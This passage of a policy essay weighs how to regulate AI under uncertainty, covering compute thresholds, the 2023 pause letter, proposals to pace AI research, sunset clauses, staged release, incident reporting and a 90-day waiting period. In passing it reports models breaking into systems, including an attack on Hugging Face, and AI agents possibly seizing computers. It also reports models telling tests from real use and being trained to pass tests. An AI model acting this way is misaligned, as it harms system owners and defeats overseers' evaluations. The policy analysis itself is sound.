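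Rules about a fast-changing technology may also stop working but remain a burden. Suppose that a law applies to any model whose training takes more than 10^26 operations, and that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability tenfold each year. If a model is just over the threshold this year, a developer could match it next year with about a tenth of the operations. The law would then miss models as capable as those that had worried legislators, while still burdening anyone who trained a larger one. Legislators could keep lowering the threshold, but each time the law would cover more ordinary research.

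Casper and colleagues respond with historical examples. A cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 that it should not act on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence. S. J. Green, who had been head of research at British American Tobacco, later called a demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". Companies used similar arguments about acid rain, ozone depletion and climate change. All four dangers were real, so these cases show that companies can use demands for evidence to delay good rules, but not how often such demands have prevented bad ones. That is harder to measure, because a bad rule that was never adopted has no victims to count.

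*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, because AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Companies face the same dilemma, and in 2025 several added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. However, a company can change a safeguard much more easily than a government can change a law.

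*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes preparing now for some severe harms and deferring action on other risks until more evidence is available. Deferral is safe only if researchers detect a danger before it does damage. The paper predicts that they will, as long as safety research speeds up along with AI development.

### Losing the ability to restrict later

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is less confident that the warning will come in time. In *The Closing Window* (2026), he asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI if they eventually decide they must. Barnett wants to keep open the choice to restrict, whereas the option-value arguments about land use concerned keeping a forest so that people could still choose to build on it.

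The restriction he has in mind is an international ban on training models with more than a set amount of computing. To enforce it, governments would gather AI chips into data centres that they could monitor. He lists 15 developments that would make this harder. He considers five of them almost impossible to reverse, including better algorithms and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model.

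Even creating such a model could be irreversible. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 processors, but running it takes only a few. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government could order a company to delete a model, but it could not prove to a rival government that no copy had survived.

Barnett wants governments to track chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, and make AI companies report what their models can do and what has gone wrong. Governments could also station inspectors at the companies, as American regulators do at nuclear power plants. He does not propose stopping AI development today, but he thinks these measures would cost relatively little and should start soon, because nobody knows where the points of no return are.

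This last argument is hard to limit, because if no measurement can show how close the window is to closing, the case for acting early will look the same every year. Some of his measures are also restrictions with hidden drawbacks. He suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and having them use chips in large data centres remotely instead. Nobody could then list the experiments a small laboratory would have tried with its own machines. Compulsory reporting is easier to defend, since it is fairly cheap, a government can drop it later, and it would help to show whether the rest of his plan is necessary.

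### The pause that did not happen

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter put the burden of proof on developers, saying that they should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) defend a similar approach in international law. They argue that states must act against a possible threat of extinction even while scientists disagree about how likely it is. They note that the companies did not pause.

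Koh and Sanguanmoo, who proposed the adaptive speed limit, think in hindsight that the letter was premature. They write that more powerful models have not caused significant harm, and that people have learned a great deal about AI's benefits and dangers from building them.

They can reach this verdict only because the pause did not happen. If the companies had stopped and kept extending the pause until they were confident about the risks, the most powerful model in use might still be GPT-4. Critics of the pause would be guessing at what later models could have done, and its supporters could point to three quiet years as a sign that it was working. A pause of exactly six months would have hidden much less, because it would have delayed the evidence by only half a year. But the letter made further progress depend on confidence about the risks, and most of what researchers now know about powerful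 models comes from studying them.

The verdict also lacks half of the comparison, because people have seen what happened without a pause but not what researchers and legislators would have done with six extra months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, argues that the time would have been of little use because the models of 2023 were too weak to show the faults that matter now. He compares studying them to learning about human psychology from bacteria. He is not a neutral judge, since his company would have had to stop its own work, but his argument is a plausible reason to think that a later pause would have achieved more.

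The absence of disaster is weak evidence about whether the letter was justified at the time. Someone who put the chance of serious harm at 5% would have put the chance of no such harm at 95%, so the outcome is almost as likely on her view as on the view that there was no danger at all.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's verdict appears in a version of their paper dated 2 June 2026. Seven weeks later, OpenAI and then Anthropic began disclosing break-ins by their models. The damage was small, so it may still be true that powerful models have done no significant harm. But in September, Amodei gave the attack on Hugging Face as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. The other was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of AI agents with similar faults could take control of computers across the internet.

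The six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have ended long before these incidents, so they do not show that the letter was right. The pause might have delayed them to early 2027, with more safety research done in the meantime, or it might have made no difference. The incidents also happened because companies kept developing models after GPT-4. If they had stopped there, Amodei would not have the evidence he now uses to argue for slowing down.

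### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. This request is close to Barnett's position, since the tools would make a later slowdown possible without requiring one now.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a general pause but outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators inside the companies. It would also limit how quickly companies could use new models to build better ones. Parekh's *AI* (2026), citing Reuters, gives the proposed wait before such use as 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which could lengthen over time, for its own new models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines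 plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no safety incident prompted the delay. If so, the delay will be a little easier to evaluate than Connecticut's crackdown on speeding, which followed an exceptionally bad year. The advantage is limited because Amodei's general case for slowing down did follow a bad summer.

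David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, opposes this approach. In September he asked why companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). He told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). After Amodei published his November plan, Sacks called it "regulatory capture", the term for companies turning regulation to their own advantage (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). Dave Karpf, who wants more regulation, is also suspicious. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he asks whether the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow.

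Anthropic has shown that a company can slow down without permission, as Sacks said. But its 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to impose. The difference may reflect how far a company expects to fall behind if it waits alone. Companies also cannot simply agree to wait together, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult without government support.

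The charge of capture is harder to assess. If every company had to wait equally long, the gaps between them would stay roughly the same, and the leader would usually have to wait first. Audits and paperwork are more likely to protect Anthropic, because they can cost a small company almost as much as a large one. People could test the charge by counting the new developers that enter the market before and after the law. The rule could be a good one even if Anthropic gained from it, so the suspicion is mainly a reason to have someone other than Anthropic collect the evidence.

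Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on an approval regime (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability lets people use a product and makes the company pay if it harms them, so it preserves evidence about benefits. Lawsuits can also force companies to hand over internal records. But that evidence comes only after someone has been harmed and has traced the harm to the product, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe. The European Union's strict liability rules take effect on 9 December 2026, so researchers may soon be able to compare results there with those in the United States.

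### Rules that expire

A sunset clause sets a date on which a rule lapses unless legislators renew it. It puts the burden of proof on people who want to keep the rule, but produces useful evidence only if someone has to measure the rule's effects before that date.

In 1994, the US Congress banned many semi-automatic "assault weapons" and large ammunition magazines for ten years and ordered a study of the results. The criminologist Christopher Koper led a later evaluation for the Justice Department, published in 2004. In the places he studied, the share of gun crimes involving assault weapons had fallen by 17% to 72%, but he found no clear reduction in gun violence overall. Criminals had used assault weapons in no more than about 8% of gun crimes before the ban, and they often switched to other guns. The law let people keep and resell the millions of large magazines they already had, so Koper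 thought it was too early for a firm judgment. The ban expired in September 2004.

The clause forced Congress to decide before the evidence was available. Legislators should therefore base the expiry date on how long the effects will take to appear. No politically realistic date would be late enough for a disease that takes thirty years to develop.

A sunset clause can also fail because renewal becomes routine. In 1988 Congress passed a ten-year ban on guns that metal detectors cannot find, and it has renewed the ban four times. Congress may have been right to renew it each time, but a vote to renew is not evidence that a rule works.

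### Rules that vary by place or by day

A government can choose where or when a restriction applies, rather than waiting for places to adopt different rules. In 1961 and 1962, Sweden experimented by applying a speed limit on some days and not on others, matching each day in the first year to a comparable day in the second. There were about 23 accidents a day without the limit and about 19 with it, a difference of 18%. The days with a limit tended to come in blocks, so a spell of bad weather could have distorted the result. Still, the experiment produced better evidence than Connecticut got by imposing its crackdown everywhere at once.

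Other experiments vary the rule by place. The Netherlands is letting licensed growers supply cannabis to shops in ten municipalities, and researchers are comparing these municipalities with others where growing remains illegal. The ten volunteered, so they may differ from the others in ways that affect the results.

These designs work poorly when people or effects cross the boundary, as they did between wet and dry American counties. Researchers would learn little from restricting an AI model in one state if residents could connect through a computer in another. A developer could instead vary access by account, giving a new ability to a random half of its users. That would show what the ability does for individuals, but not what happens when a whole profession has it. Comparing the two groups would also miss some of the harm if people with access can harm people without it.

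### Sandboxes and staged release

A regulatory sandbox lets selected companies try a product on real customers under supervision, with some of the usual rules relaxed. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened an influential one for financial technology in 2016. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), by the economists Giulio Cornelli, Sebastian Doerr, Leonardo Gambacorta and a colleague, compared companies that had entered with others that joined later. It found that companies raised about 15% more capital after entering.

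That is a benefit to the companies and perhaps a sign that investors trusted them more. It does not show whether customers were better off, or whether the rules outside the sandbox were too strict. To answer those questions, the regulator would have to record customers' losses and complaints, preferably alongside those of similar customers who did not use the product. Sandbox results can also mislead because the regulator picks promising companies and watches them closely. Companies may treat customers worse once the supervision ends.

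OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 produced useful comparisons between versions, but OpenAI released each version to the whole public at once, so nobody could compare members of the public who had access with similar people who did not. A better design is to choose at random who gets access first. Health workers in the Gambia could not introduce a hepatitis B vaccine across the whole country at once, so from 1986 they introduced it area by area in random order. Children in areas still waiting served as a comparison for those who had received the vaccine.

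A developer could do the same with a withheld model, for example by giving hospitals access in random order. Each stage has to last long enough for problems to appear, and the developer should decide beforehand what result would stop the next stage. Otherwise the stage delays release without testing anything. If the last stage is publishing the model's parameters, staged release offers no protection at that point, because the developer cannot withdraw them.

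### Outside researchers and incident reports

When a company restricts its own product, outsiders must either have access to it or trust the company. Casper and colleagues suggest requiring developers to disclose whether they protect researchers from legal action or other penalties for testing their models. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, who would have the same kind of access as employees and would check that the company keeps its safety promises and report incidents. Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators of this kind.

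Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but that system can fail. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings. In its own review, the Federal Reserve concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and had not done enough to make it fix the ones they found. Evaluators may likewise discover a problem and be unable to do anything about it. They may also hesitate to publish if the company can end their access.

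Incident reports cost less to collect and can reveal small failures before a large one happens. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation. Pilots who unintentionally break a rule and promptly report it can usually avoid a penalty, which gives them a reason to admit mistakes. But nobody knows how many incidents go unreported, so NASA warns against using the reports to estimate how common a problem is.

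An AI company can avoid part of this difficulty because it can search its own records. Anthropic could report that about one in 23,500 test runs had involved a serious incident only because it knew how many runs it had searched. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents. These reports would be far more useful if developers also stated in each one how many runs they had examined and how thoroughly. Without that information, readers couldn't tell whether a rise in reports meant that models had become more dangerous or that companies had become more honest.

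### Forecasts and repeal criteria

Before a restriction starts, its supporters and opponents can write down what they expect to happen with and without it. Legislators can also say what evidence would lead them to lift it. This makes it harder for anyone to treat every result as support for what they already believed.

A criterion for lifting a restriction is useless if the restriction itself prevents people from meeting it. The strictest drug schedule had this fault, because it obstructed the trials that could establish a medical use. A promise to lift a ban after five years without an accident has the opposite fault, because an effective ban will prevent accidents however dangerous the activity is. Better criteria rely on evidence that the restriction leaves available, such as laboratory tests, supervised trials, or results from countries with a different rule.

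A criterion can also be too vague to bind anyone. According to Faisal, Anthropic will extend its training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Since the company decides what would satisfy it, outsiders cannot tell whether it resumes training because the delay worked or because competition had become too strong. With a precise criterion, a company might train its model to pass the test without removing the underlying fault, a risk that Fazl Barez raised.

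### The first day of a waiting period

Suppose Congress adopts Amodei's proposal and makes companies wait 90 days before they use a much stronger model to help build the next one. This restriction would be easier to evaluate than most, because the wait applies to each model separately and then ends. Evaluators can also test the model during the wait.

If evaluators record the day they find each fault, they can estimate what a shorter wait would have missed. Suppose 40 models go through the process in two years and evaluators find 12 serious faults, seven by day 14, three more by day 60 and two after that. A 60-day wait would have missed two faults, and Anthropic's 14-day wait would have missed five. These figures could exaggerate the value of the longer wait, since evaluators who have 90 days may not hurry. Congress could check by randomly giving half of the models a 60-day wait, but 20 models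 in each group would be too few to detect any but a very large difference.

To estimate how much harm the wait had prevented, evaluators would need more than a count of faults. They could keep a copy of each faulty model and run it in an isolated imitation of the company's research systems to see what it would have done if it had started work immediately. The result would be uncertain because, as Bengio and colleagues warn, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Evaluators would also have to keep looking for faults after the 90 days to find out what they had missed during the wait.

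Some of the evidence has to be on record before the law takes effect. The table lists what officials would need to write down on the first day.

| What to record | Why people will need it |
|---|---|
| Which models the law covers, and when each company had planned to put them to work | To calculate how long the law really delayed them |
| How quickly models had been improving, and how many serious incidents occurred per million runs, over at least two years | To avoid comparing the results only with the bad summer of 2026 |
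| Forecasts by supporters and opponents of how many faults evaluators will find by days 14, 60 and 90 | To see whose account of the danger was more accurate |
| The research each company expects to postpone, and how far ahead of foreign competitors it is | To estimate costs that will be hard to see later |
| The number of companies developing such models, and what they spend on complying with AI rules | To test the charge that the law protects the leaders |
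| The results that would lengthen, shorten or end the wait, and the date on which the law expires | To stop either side from changing the standard afterwards |
| Who outside the companies holds the records and may publish them | To keep the companies from choosing which results people see |

The companies' original plans would be the hardest of these to recover later. Within a year or two the companies would be scheduling their research around the 90 days, and even their own managers might not know when a model would have started work without the law.
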